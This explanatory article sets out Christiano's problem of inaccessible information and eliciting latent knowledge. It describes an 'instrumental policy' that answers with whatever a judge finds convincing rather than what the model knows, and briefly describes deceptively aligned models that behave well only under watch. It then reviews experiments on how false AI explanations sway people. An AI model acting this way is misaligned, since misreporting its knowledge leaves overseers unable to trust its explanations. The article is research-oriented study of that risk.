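# Inaccessible information: why training an AI to explain itself can reward convincing answers over true ones

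## What is inaccessible information?

In research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), inaccessible information means facts that a trained model may hold and use but that its trainers have no reliable way to make it report. Paul Christiano defined the term in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). He later moved to the Alignment Research Center, which studied the same problem under the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is an obstacle to a natural plan for making AI safer, which is to train a system to explain itself when people cannot follow what it is doing. Training rewards explanations that convince the grader, and a false explanation may be just as convincing as a true one.

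Christiano starts from a model that predicts very well what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. Because Alice's words depend on her thoughts, a model that represents those thoughts in detail will predict her words better than one that doesn't, so a good enough predictor probably contains such a representation. Yet the model outputs only predictions of speech. Its developer can ask what Alice will say if somebody offers her a job, but can't directly ask what she thinks of the job. The developer can only guess at her thoughts from what the model predicts she would say under many different conditions.

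### How a model comes to hold facts that nobody asked for

A model of this sort is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A loss function scores each output, with lower scores for better outputs, and training adjusts the parameters little by little, over many examples, to lower the loss. Some methods raise a reward instead, but the difference doesn't matter here. The person or process that supplies the score is usually called the judge. For the Alice model, the judge can be a short program that compares the prediction with a transcript. For a model that writes explanations, the judge may be a person who reads two explanations and picks the better one.

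The judge's verdict can depend only on what the judge can observe, so two answers that look the same to the judge get the same score, even if only one is true. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of the field's research, summarized Christiano as saying that people know how to train models only on information that is accessible to them, but want models that also use inaccessible information.

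A model would build up the rest because it is trained to predict well. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* has a cleaner example than Alice. Imagine a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its astronomers record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, train a neural network on the records, and get highly accurate predictions many days ahead. The training loss measures only errors in position. The network may predict well because its parameters encode something like the law of gravitation, but the astronomers still have only a list of positions.

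Researchers use the term "world model" for the internal representation of how things are that a model uses to make predictions. A model "knows" a fact if its world model contains the fact and its predictions depend on it, whether or not the model is conscious. Good prediction is evidence of such knowledge, but not proof. Ptolemy's astronomers predicted the planets' movements fairly well using circles upon circles, with no notion of gravity, and a network could also predict well without representing the real causes.

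### The definition

Trainers can reach a fact, on Christiano's account, by checking it or by transfer.

The trainers can check a fact if they can test it themselves, given other facts that are already accessible. They can test a claim about what Alice will do by watching her. With a randomised experiment they can test, up to some probability, a claim about what she would do under conditions that the experimenters create. They cannot test a claim about what she would do under conditions that nobody can create, or a claim about her thoughts. Some facts are easier to check than others, since some tests take a minute and others cost a fortune. For his purposes, Christiano counts a fact as checkable if the trainers can test it even once during training.

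Information that nobody tests can also be accessible, through transfer. The simplest model (roughly, the one with the shortest description) that outputs some accessible information X probably outputs other information too, and that information is then also accessible. Suppose that trainers score a model on its predictions for the next minute, hour and day, and that the simplest model which does well is an accurate physical simulation. Running that simulation for longer may give the state of things in a month or a year. Christiano calls this kind of transfer "dicey" and does not claim to know whether long-range predictions are accessible.

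Information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set that is closed under checking and transfer, and inaccessible otherwise. "Closed" means that applying either operation to members of the set never produces anything outside it. We can picture building the set in rounds. It starts with what people can observe unaided. Each round then adds whatever people can check using what is already in the set, along with anything else that the simplest models of those facts output. The process ends when a round adds nothing new.

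The word "smallest" excludes facts that can be verified only from each other. Suppose an auditor could verify a bank's ledger if she knew the true balances, and could verify the balances if she knew that the ledger was accurate. A set containing both facts would be closed, because each supports the other, but someone who started with neither could never verify either.

Alice's thoughts fail both tests, though it is less obvious why they fail the transfer test. The simplest predictor of her words may contain a good model of her mind, but it stores that model as numbers arranged for prediction. To answer "What is Alice thinking?" in English, it would need extra machinery to translate those numbers into a description. That machinery would make the predictor longer without improving its predictions, so the simplest predictor lacks it. Christiano calls this missing part the "last mile", since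 the predictor already does almost all the work of inferring Alice's thoughts and lacks only the means to report them.

Today's chatbots will answer the question about Alice fluently, but that alone does not make her thoughts accessible. They have learned to produce the kind of sentences that people write about one another's thoughts, and these sentences may not agree with the representation they use to predict her next words.

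### Ten pairs of questions

Christiano gives ten pairs to show where the line between accessible and inaccessible information might fall. He calls them candidates because, for several, the answer depends on what people can measure and how far models transfer.

| Candidate for accessible | Candidate for inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| The figures on a financial statement | How much money its owner really has |
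| Whether someone is coughing | What their immune system is doing |
| How senators will vote | Which alliances and bargains exist in the senate |
| What a computer's screen shows | Whether an intruder has compromised the computer |
| A company's market price | What its intellectual property is really worth |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to observe |
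| What the news shows of a place 5,000 miles away | What is happening in that place |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether the argument is correct |
| What will happen tomorrow | What will happen in a year, if models do not transfer that far |

Christiano argues that even the bank balance is harder to settle than it looks. An account holder can directly check only what she will see when she looks at the statement. The statement matters to her because of other facts, such as who effectively controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money. She could try spending some, but that tests only one payment on one day, and somebody managing what she sees could easily arrange for a small payment to go through. Christiano says that even what would happen if she spent the money may be inaccessible.

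The problem is more direct with the compromised computer, because an intruder who controls the machine also controls what it displays. The owner sees a normal screen whether or not the intruder is there, so she needs another way to check, and a reason to trust it.

Hidden damage in a machine is near the border between accessible and inaccessible information. Suppose engineers train a model on vibration readings from turbines to predict which will fail. A hairline crack explains both the readings and the failure, so a model that represents the crack predicts better, though the engineers score it only on failures. They could check for a crack by cutting the turbine open. Under Christiano's broad definition of accessible information, that counts as a test even though it destroys the turbine, and a model trained on a few turbines that were cut open might also work on those still running. A question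 about next year can also be checked eventually, but the answer will come too late to be used in the training loss.

It is easy to measure whether an argument is convincing by showing it to the judge and recording the verdict. Its correctness is accessible in some areas, such as mathematics, where a program can verify a formal proof line by line, but not in most of life. This pair matters most for a model that explains itself, because an explanation is an argument for believing something, and training can score whether it convinces the judge but usually not whether it is correct. The two properties are also less closely connected than those in the other pairs. A crack is a main cause of a turbine's failure, but correctness is only one of the things that make people accept an argument, alongside familiarity, confident wording and agreement with what they already believed.

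One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that every item in the right-hand column is a fact. Some may just take a lot of work to find out, while others may have no unique answer. The commenter put Alice's thoughts in the second group, since there may be no single thing she is really thinking, only more and less useful descriptions of her. This doubt is somewhat plausible for Alice but much less so for the crack or the intruder, so it narrows the class of inaccessible facts but doesn't eliminate it. Another commenter pointed out that inaccessibility can be desirable. He would like a model of himself that predicts when he will need medical supplies but that nobody can query about his thoughts.

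### Theories and intuitions

People already accept claims of this kind. Physicists inferred the electron from the behaviour of objects large enough to see, and the only justification for a theory may be that it has predicted well so far and so probably will again. A theory's claims, such as that the Higgs boson has a certain mass, are alien to anyone who has not learned the theory. This does not worry Christiano much, because scientific hypotheses are usually extremely simple. Physicists can write one down, teach it to a sceptic and work out what else would follow from it. Flint's astronomers can be fairly hopeful for the same reason. If their network does encode gravitation, it contains a short law that somebody could find.

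Christiano is "much more scared" of intuition. Someone may sense that Alice dislikes him, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. He can say little about why, except that the feeling comes from many impressions built up over a long time and has a good record. He can't reduce it to a simple law. Trusting such a judgement means trusting whatever fitted past experience best. Christiano notes that this begins to look a lot like machine learning, where a search picks the model that fits the data and may well pick one that nobody understands or that behaves badly in new circumstances. People can at least draw on their own similar intuitions when they judge a human expert's, but they have less to go on with a network trained on more data than anyone could read in a lifetime.

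### Hubinger's objection

The weakest part of the definition is transfer, which Evan Hubinger challenged in the comments. Filan (2021) introduces Hubinger in an earlier interview as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a former OpenAI intern under Christiano. Hubinger could not see why the outputs of the simplest model should count as accessible. That model gets the checkable answers right, but it might output something false or misleading on the uncheckable ones, leaving the trainers no better off than before.

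Christiano replied that he had meant only correct transfer. If a model trained on other facts puts Neptune's weight at 100 kilograms, its weight has not become accessible. It is accessible if the model gets the weight right, or at least if the model's answers are real evidence about the weight and that evidence is itself accessible. He conceded in the same reply that the idea is hard to formalize.

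He did sketch a more formal version. Let a possible world be a complete way that things might be, and treat each question as a function *f* that takes a world and returns the answer in that world. "How much does Neptune weigh?" returns about 10²⁶ kilograms for the real world and other figures for others. A function *f\** is accessible by checking if people can check a claimed value of it, with the help of oracles (imaginary devices that always return the right value) for the other accessible functions. It is accessible by transfer if people can find an encoding *R*, which turns functions into inputs, and a particular input *r\**, such that

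the simplest function mapping *R*(*f*) → *f*(real world) for every accessible *f* also maps *r\** → *f\**(real world).

In machine learning terms, the accessible questions and their true answers are the training set, and *r\** is a new prompt. Transfer succeeds if the simplest model that fits the training set answers *r\** correctly.

Christiano warned that this version is more formal but somewhat less correct, and read literally it does let in too much. Nothing in it ties *r\** to the meaning of *f\**. If the true answer to an uncheckable yes-or-no question is "yes", then the encoding of any accessible question whose answer is "yes" will serve as *r\**, and the uncheckable question will count as accessible by luck. Reading "can find" as "can knowingly find" could exclude such cases, but people would then have to recognise that the answer *r\** produces is the true one, which they cannot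 do for an uncheckable question.

Hubinger's reply raised a practical problem with the same weakness. He argued that a correct transfer helps only people who know it is correct. Without a strong guarantee that the model is robust, they must treat everything obtained by transfer as suspect, and a true answer that nobody can tell from a false one is in a sense still inaccessible. He seems right. The definition classifies facts by whether the model reports them accurately, regardless of whether anyone has grounds to believe the report. For example, a team could have a model that predicts next year's events very well and have no way to know that its predictions are accurate until next year.

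Christiano cautions that, despite the name, readers should not yet conclude that inaccessible information is impossible to get. Checking answers does not bring it out, and neither does transfer from training on checkable facts, but further training aimed at extracting it might. The obvious attempt is to ask the Alice model about Alice's thoughts and reward consistent, plausible answers, because nobody can score them for truth. This training might produce what Christiano calls the intended policy, which reports what the model's own representation contains, or the instrumental policy, which outputs whatever answer will score best with the judge.

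## Why does rewarding good explanations not single out the true ones?

Christiano argues that rewarding the Alice model for plausible, consistent answers about Alice's thoughts will not single out the truthful model. His six-step argument compares three policies, M, M\* and BAD, where a policy is a rule for turning questions into answers.

1. M is the model that the developer already has. It answers checkable questions, such as what Alice will say next, as well as its world model allows. It has nothing useful to offer on the rest.
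2. M\* is the model she wants, and it follows the intended policy. It uses the same world model as M, plus the "last mile" of machinery that puts Alice's thoughts into words. Training on checkable questions alone won't produce that, so she needs a loss on which M does worse than M\*.
3. Such a loss is easy to write. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the penalty for giving answer *y* to question *x*. If people can check the question, *L* is low when *y* is correct. If they can't, *L* is low when *y* sounds plausible and fits the model's other answers. M does badly on the uncheckable questions, because inventing a credible story also takes machinery that M lacks.
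4. The developer computes *L* during training, so its values are accessible by definition. "What penalty will *y* get on *x*?" is the same kind of question as "What will Alice say next?", and M can predict the answer.
5. Another policy can use that prediction. On input *x*, it outputs the *y* for which *L*(*x*, *y*) is lowest. This is BAD, the instrumental policy.
6. Since BAD gives the lowest-penalty answer to every question, M\* can never beat it. If M\* passes a test that the developer has built into *L*, so does BAD.

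The loss therefore separates M from M\*, as she intended, but it doesn't separate M\* from BAD.

Christiano describes BAD as replacing whatever question the developer asks with another, roughly "What answer to this will make the person training me happiest?" The swap makes no difference when the answer can be checked. If she asks what Alice will say tomorrow, the answer can be checked against a transcript, so M's own best prediction has the lowest expected penalty. The swap matters when she asks whether Alice is actually happy. M\* translates its model of Alice's psychology into words, while BAD works out which answer the developer would find most believable. The developer could read thousands of correct predictions about Alice's speech without learning which of the two policies she has.

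Cross-examination doesn't obviously help. The developer might ask about Alice's mood in ten different ways and penalise contradictions. M\* would pass because all its answers come from one representation of Alice, but BAD could also pass by settling on one believable story and answering every question from it. Christiano admits that consistency checks complicate the argument, and a story that survives many questions is harder to construct than a single answer. He still thinks the basic idea is solid, because any check the developer adds to *L* becomes one more thing for M to predict.

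### Weak models and strong ones

Step 6 assumes that BAD knows the loss exactly. In practice it has only M's estimate. Write *E*(*x*, *y*) for that estimate, so that BAD outputs the *y* with the lowest *E*(*x*, *y*). If the estimate is never wrong by more than some amount ε, then

*L*(*x*, BAD(*x*)) ≤ *L*(*x*, M\*(*x*)) + 2ε.

The factor of two covers the worst case, where M underestimates the penalty for BAD's answer by ε and overestimates the penalty for the honest answer by ε.

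Suppose the judge would give the honest answer about Alice a penalty of 0.2 and a clumsy falsehood a penalty of 0.6. A weak model, whose predictions of the penalty can be off by up to 0.3, might predict 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.3 for the falsehood. BAD then gives the falsehood and gets a penalty of 0.6, so training pushes the model away from that policy. A stronger model, whose predictions are off by at most 0.05, will always predict a lower penalty for the honest answer than for this falsehood. BAD will then give the honest answer, unless it can find another falsehood that the judge would penalise less.

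Christiano expects BAD to match M\* by the time both are at about human level, since the two policies use the same knowledge of the world and BAD always picks whatever scores best. He doesn't defend the exact threshold, and he acknowledges that people aren't very good at lying and that, when answers are long, no policy can try every possible paragraph to see which would score best. The length of answers is probably less of an obstacle, because M\* also has to choose its words. As one commenter on his post pointed out, the instruction to respond honestly doesn't determine a response. An honest speaker still has to decide which true things to mention, how precisely, and with what caveats, which requires some idea of what the listener wants to know. So M\* will already have much of the skill at modelling its audience that BAD needs.

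This makes early tests hard to interpret. A weak model can't predict the judge well enough to gain much from the instrumental policy, but it also knows little that the judge doesn't. Training it to explain itself may work well, but that is little evidence that the same training would work on a model that can predict both Alice and the developer.

### Planets in a world without Newton

The argument also holds for questions that don't involve minds or feelings. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* applies it to the astronomers without Newtonian mechanics, who now want their network to explain why the planets move as they do. They train it to describe the cause along with each prediction. They don't know the true law, so they can't check the description against it. Instead, they reward accurate predictions of the planets' positions and descriptions that are short and plausible.

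M outputs positions and no description. If the network does encode gravitation, M\* outputs the same positions and adds that every body attracts every other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. BAD also outputs the same positions, but adds whatever description the astronomers are most ready to believe. Suppose they find it natural, as Descartes did, that an invisible fluid swirls around the sun and carries the planets with it. This description is short and plausible, and adding it doesn't make BAD's predictions less accurate, because it has no effect on the part of the network that produces the positions. At best, the true law is rated as highly as the fluid, and it is rated lower if the astronomers think it absurd that the sun could pull on a planet across empty space.

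They could set a harder test than plausibility by using the description to work out for themselves where the planets should be, then comparing the result with the sky. A vague story about a fluid would fail. Newton's law would pass, but so would Kepler's older account, in which each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The test picks out descriptions that predict the planets well, but a network could predict by one method and describe another. The description must also be short enough for somebody to work through, and the Alice model's full account of her mood would probably be too long.

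### Would the network contain Newton's laws at all?

Flint presumed that the network had in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, reasoning that this was surely the most compact way to predict where planets will be far into the future. One commenter called this entirely unrealistic, because ancient astronomers had made their predictions without it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues have since run something close to Flint's thought experiment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

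They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that had already learned the law of gravitation should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. In a larger version of the test, they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. A simple method given the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had built up piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one law.

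They also ran a small test on three large language models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, though all three models could presumably have recited Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. They then tested which quantities a simple linear formula could read off from inside the network. When the network received the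 last 100 positions, the formula recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. So the same kind of network ended up closer to Kepler's description or to Newton's depending on how many past positions it received, and the Keplerian version predicted better.

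Some networks do find the law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on 30 years of data for the sun, planets and large moons. Its designers extracted a formula equivalent to Newton's from it, but they had given the network a separate component for computing forces, so they knew where to look. The tests are also in dispute. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to examine it can corrupt the physics it has learned. If so, the further training in Vafa's test might have damaged some of what the test was meant to detect. That wouldn't explain Liu's result, which came from reading the network without adapting it.

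On balance, the commenter was right to doubt that the network in Flint's story "presumably" contains Newton's law. A general-purpose network can predict planetary motion very well without the law, and in Liu's experiments it did so more accurately by fitting curves. If the law isn't in the network, no training scheme can extract it, and the astronomers must find it some other way.

The argument about incentives requires much less, only that the network predicts by a method the astronomers can't check and that descriptions are rewarded when the astronomers find them convincing. If the network fits ellipses, M\* describes the ellipses, while BAD still outputs whatever the astronomers will find convincing. If the network uses a patchwork of rules of thumb, the honest description is long and ugly, so a reward for short, plausible descriptions favors others over it.

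Modern judges could be misled too. Because they believe in gravity, they would reward a network for citing Newton even if it used ellipses to make its predictions. The network's statement about planets would be true, but it wouldn't faithfully explain the prediction. Another commenter on Flint's post thought the bigger problem was that nothing connects the description to what goes on in the network.

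Even a correct extra output may have little to do with how a network makes its predictions. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained planetary transformers to report quantities such as force and angular momentum. They scored the reports against the true values, a check Flint's astronomers could not make. Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts, but they found that, in general, better reports of physical quantities did not automatically make long-range predictions more reliable.

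### The naive training strategy

In 2021 Christiano restated the problem for a simpler kind of training, which he called the naive training strategy. A developer trains one AI both to do a task, such as making money for her, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into her account or what Bob is thinking. She trains it to answer questions using only ones that people can answer reliably, with their answers as the targets. She wants it to tell her whatever it knows. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell her so, and if it expects the merger because it inferred that the executives have been in talks for a month, it should tell her that too.

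This strategy drops the most suspicious part of *L*. Uncheckable questions never come up in training, so nobody rewards plausible answers to them. Instead, the developer hopes that an AI which has learned to answer thousands of easy questions truthfully will generalise that honesty to questions that are too hard for people.

Many researchers expect something like this to work. Christiano, who had been discussing alignment with machine learning researchers for about seven years, reported that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get smart enough models to generalise honestly. They have some grounds for this hope. The AI already has the facts, since it uses them to make money. Nearly all the answers it learns from are true, and the single rule "say what you believe" fits all of the true ones. There may also be a simple way to translate from the AI's world model into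 English.

The rule "say what a person would say" fits the training examples as well as "say what is true" does. If people answer a question reliably, both rules give the correct answer. They give different answers only on questions that people would get wrong or couldn't answer, and the developer has deliberately left those out to keep her data clean, so no example in the training set can distinguish the two rules. A different loss wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the AI could learn to game that one instead. Later papers call the honest policy the direct translator, because it reports what the model internally represents. The policy that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence is called the human simulator, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both names.

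Christiano gave two reasons to fear that training would produce the human simulator. First, people make predictable mistakes even on questions they think they can answer, and a policy that copies those mistakes will fit the data better than an honest one. Second, an AI that makes money has to predict people anyway and can reuse that ability to predict their answers, whereas honest translation may require a new ability. A commenter added that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so an AI that has to match a person's exact words must learn a lot about how that person thinks. Christiano agreed that developers would have to do something clever before honesty could plausibly be the best-scoring policy. He suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, but thought this still had many problems.

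The naive strategy may still work, but because two rules fit the training answers equally well, its success depends on which one the training process tends to find. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Many alignment researchers were already very sceptical of the whole project in 2021. Christiano had also avoided the naive strategy, for fear of the instrumental policy, and he disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method. He wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem was hard before concluding that it was hard.

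### No hidden goal is needed

Readers may picture BAD as a schemer, which some researchers do worry about. In the scenario they call deceptive alignment, a model has acquired a goal that differs from the one its developers intended. It behaves well during training to avoid being modified, and pursues its own goal once it can do so safely.

BAD needs none of this, because it is a rule for choosing answers. A model can follow it without caring what happens after it answers, wanting power, or planning from one question to the next. Christiano called the two ideas closely related, but said that his makes sense without first defining alignment or optimisers (systems that search for whatever best serves a goal). He often had in mind models that are "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss, rather than ones that do so to gain influence. Friedl and colleagues also separate the two problems, noting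 that an AI may deceive people in pursuit of its goals, and that even an otherwise benign AI may fail to generalise honestly.

The difference affects what a developer should test for. A deceptively aligned model behaves differently when it concludes that nobody is watching, so she might catch it by making it believe that training is over. BAD may well tell people what they would find convincing both during training and after it, so that test could miss it. To catch BAD, she needs questions that she can answer correctly but that the model expects its judge to get wrong.

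## When does a true explanation convince people less than a false one?

Suppose a model predicts each day whether Bob will refuse ice cream, and its developer wants a reason for every prediction. Bob refuses every third day, whatever the weather. The model bases its predictions on this pattern, so the true explanation for a refusal is that it's the third day. A false explanation is that Bob doesn't want ice cream when it's cold. Most people would find the false explanation more convincing, because many people avoid ice cream in cold weather and hardly anyone refuses it every third day.

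The judge has a record of nine days. Bob refused on days 3, 6 and 9, and by chance these were also the only cold days, so both explanations fit the record. She reasonably picks the weather. Suppose that before seeing the record she thought the weather habit was 20 times as likely as the counting habit. Because the record fits both habits, those odds stay roughly the same.

Day 12 is warm, and Bob refuses again. If he counts days, he was certain to refuse. If he goes by the weather, he would rarely refuse on a warm day, say one time in 50. The judge's odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the weather therefore fall to 20 × 1/50, or 0.4 to 1, which is 2.5 to 1 in favour of counting. If day 15 is also warm and Bob refuses, the odds in favour of counting rise to 125 to 1.

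The judge could catch the false explanation because it implied something she could check about warm days. But a model that follows the instrumental policy could change its explanation. It would still correctly predict the refusal on day 12, because its predictions come from the three-day pattern, and could then give a new reason, such as a large lunch. To prevent this, the judge can ask for a general rule in advance and test it on later days.

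That check works for the weather, but not for every explanation. Suppose the model's rule is that Bob refuses when he feels a little low, and that nobody else can observe any sign of his mood. The rule then fits whether he refuses or accepts. The judge can catch a false explanation only if it implies something the judge can check.

### What the judge's mistakes cost an honest model

Christiano showed that the instrumental policy can always match an honest one. If the judge sometimes prefers a falsehood to the truth, the instrumental policy can do better than the honest one.

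Suppose training includes 1,000 questions and gives a point for each answer the judge accepts. She accepts the truth on 900 of them and rejects it on the other 100 because some falsehood seems more plausible. The intended policy scores at most 900, however much the model knows. The instrumental policy can score up to 1,000 by telling the truth on the 900 and giving the more plausible falsehood on the other 100. The largest possible gap is 100 points in 1,000, which is the rate at which she rejects the truth in favour of a falsehood.

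To collect those points, the model has to predict the judge. If it misreads her on 40 questions, it scores 960 and still beats the 900 of a perfectly informed honest model, but if it misreads her on 150, it scores 850 and loses. The two policies break even when the model is wrong about the judge as often as the judge is wrong about the truth. So a better judge helps even if she isn't perfect. If she cuts her mistakes from 100 to 10, the instrumental policy has to predict her correctly more than 99% of the time to win, instead of more than 90%.

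The judge's mistakes favour the instrumental policy only if they are regular enough for a model to learn. When she accidentally presses the wrong button, no model can predict it, so both policies lose equally. A mistake also favours neither policy if she would accept either the truth or a falsehood, because both are then rewarded.

The 10% gap matters even though 900 honest answers earned full marks, because the two policies differ only on the other 100 questions, where the honest policy scores lower.

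### Why a judge rejects the truth

Bob's judge reasoned well but went wrong because her nine days of evidence could not settle the matter. Thinking harder would not have helped her, since she needed evidence from a warm third day.

Other mistakes come from bias, where people respond to something in an explanation that has little to do with its truth. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 experiment in which Langer and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. People also tend to accept explanations that fit what they already believe, so a model that has learned a judge's opinions can make a falsehood more convincing by matching it to those opinions.

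The truth may also depend on a concept that the judge doesn't have. A doctor in 1800 would have found it easier to believe that a patient's cough came from bad air than from living things too small to see. The judge has to learn the new concept before the true explanation can convince them, but they can believe a falsehood in familiar terms straight away.

Finally, the truth may be complicated. A model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans might add up 400 weak signals. The true explanation is then a list of 400 small contributions. The reader wants a reason, and there isn't one simple enough for her to take in. "She missed two payments last year" is much more satisfying, even if those payments made almost no difference to the prediction. The length of the list is probably not the only problem, because *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan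 and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations.

### Experiments in which false explanations persuaded people

Danry and colleagues tested how false explanations affect people's beliefs. In their study, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. The study collected 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others saw a verdict with a reason. Both groups received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because".

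A deceptive verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. The effects were larger for true headlines, where the deceptive verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations moved ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison is the most relevant to training, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had not preregistered it, meaning they hadn't committed to it before collecting the data. A bigger shift also doesn't necessarily mean a more convincing explanation, because somebody who already believes a true headline has little room to move when an honest explanation supports it and a lot of room when a deceptive one attacks it. And participants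 didn't choose between an honest and a deceptive explanation of the same headline, as a judge comparing two answers would.

Deceptive explanations were less effective for false headlines when their logic was invalid, meaning that the reason given would not have established the verdict even if it had been true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower in these cases. For true headlines, the quality of the logic made no significant difference. So readers do notice some invalid arguments. But a model can avoid this by arguing validly from a false premise, and readers can't discover that the premise is false by checking the logic.

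People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not measurably harder to deceive. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

Readers often know little about the subjects of headlines. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used common-sense questions instead, on which people ought to be hard to mislead. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge of everyday life, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o, a later model, wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it by pointing out that many people share theirs.

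Participants gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

| Argument shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
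| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious. When every answer came with a supporting argument, the plausibility gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. The length of the arguments had almost no effect.

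People still rated right answers as more plausible on average, so a judge who picked the more plausible answer would usually have been right. The one exception was on the social questions, where right answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72 and wrong answers with an argument for them averaged 2.81. People rated each answer separately rather than choosing between them, so this only hints at what they would choose. It suggests that a false explanation gains more when it comes with a reason to doubt the true one.

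Models have improved considerably since GPT-4o. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

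The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

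The researchers did not vary accuracy on purpose, so they can't say what would have happened if the same arguments had been true. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also different from getting her to accept an explanation of a fact. But a developer who rewarded models for persuading these participants would have rewarded them for making more claims, and would have penalised false ones very little. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but not about training, where the judge usually rates an answer soon after reading it.

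### Experiments in which explanations helped people catch errors

Explanations can also make people better judges. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. A quarter of the people saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's explanations, a human expert's explanations, or the probability the model gave each option.

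| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the model's explanations, people corrected its wrong answers far more often and did better overall than the model would have done alone (60%). They became more willing to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones, which is what a developer would want from a judge. This is strong evidence against the idea that fluent explanations only make people more likely to agree.

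Each group had only 20 people. Of the overall gain of 24 percentage points, about 16 came from people accepting more right answers and only about 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

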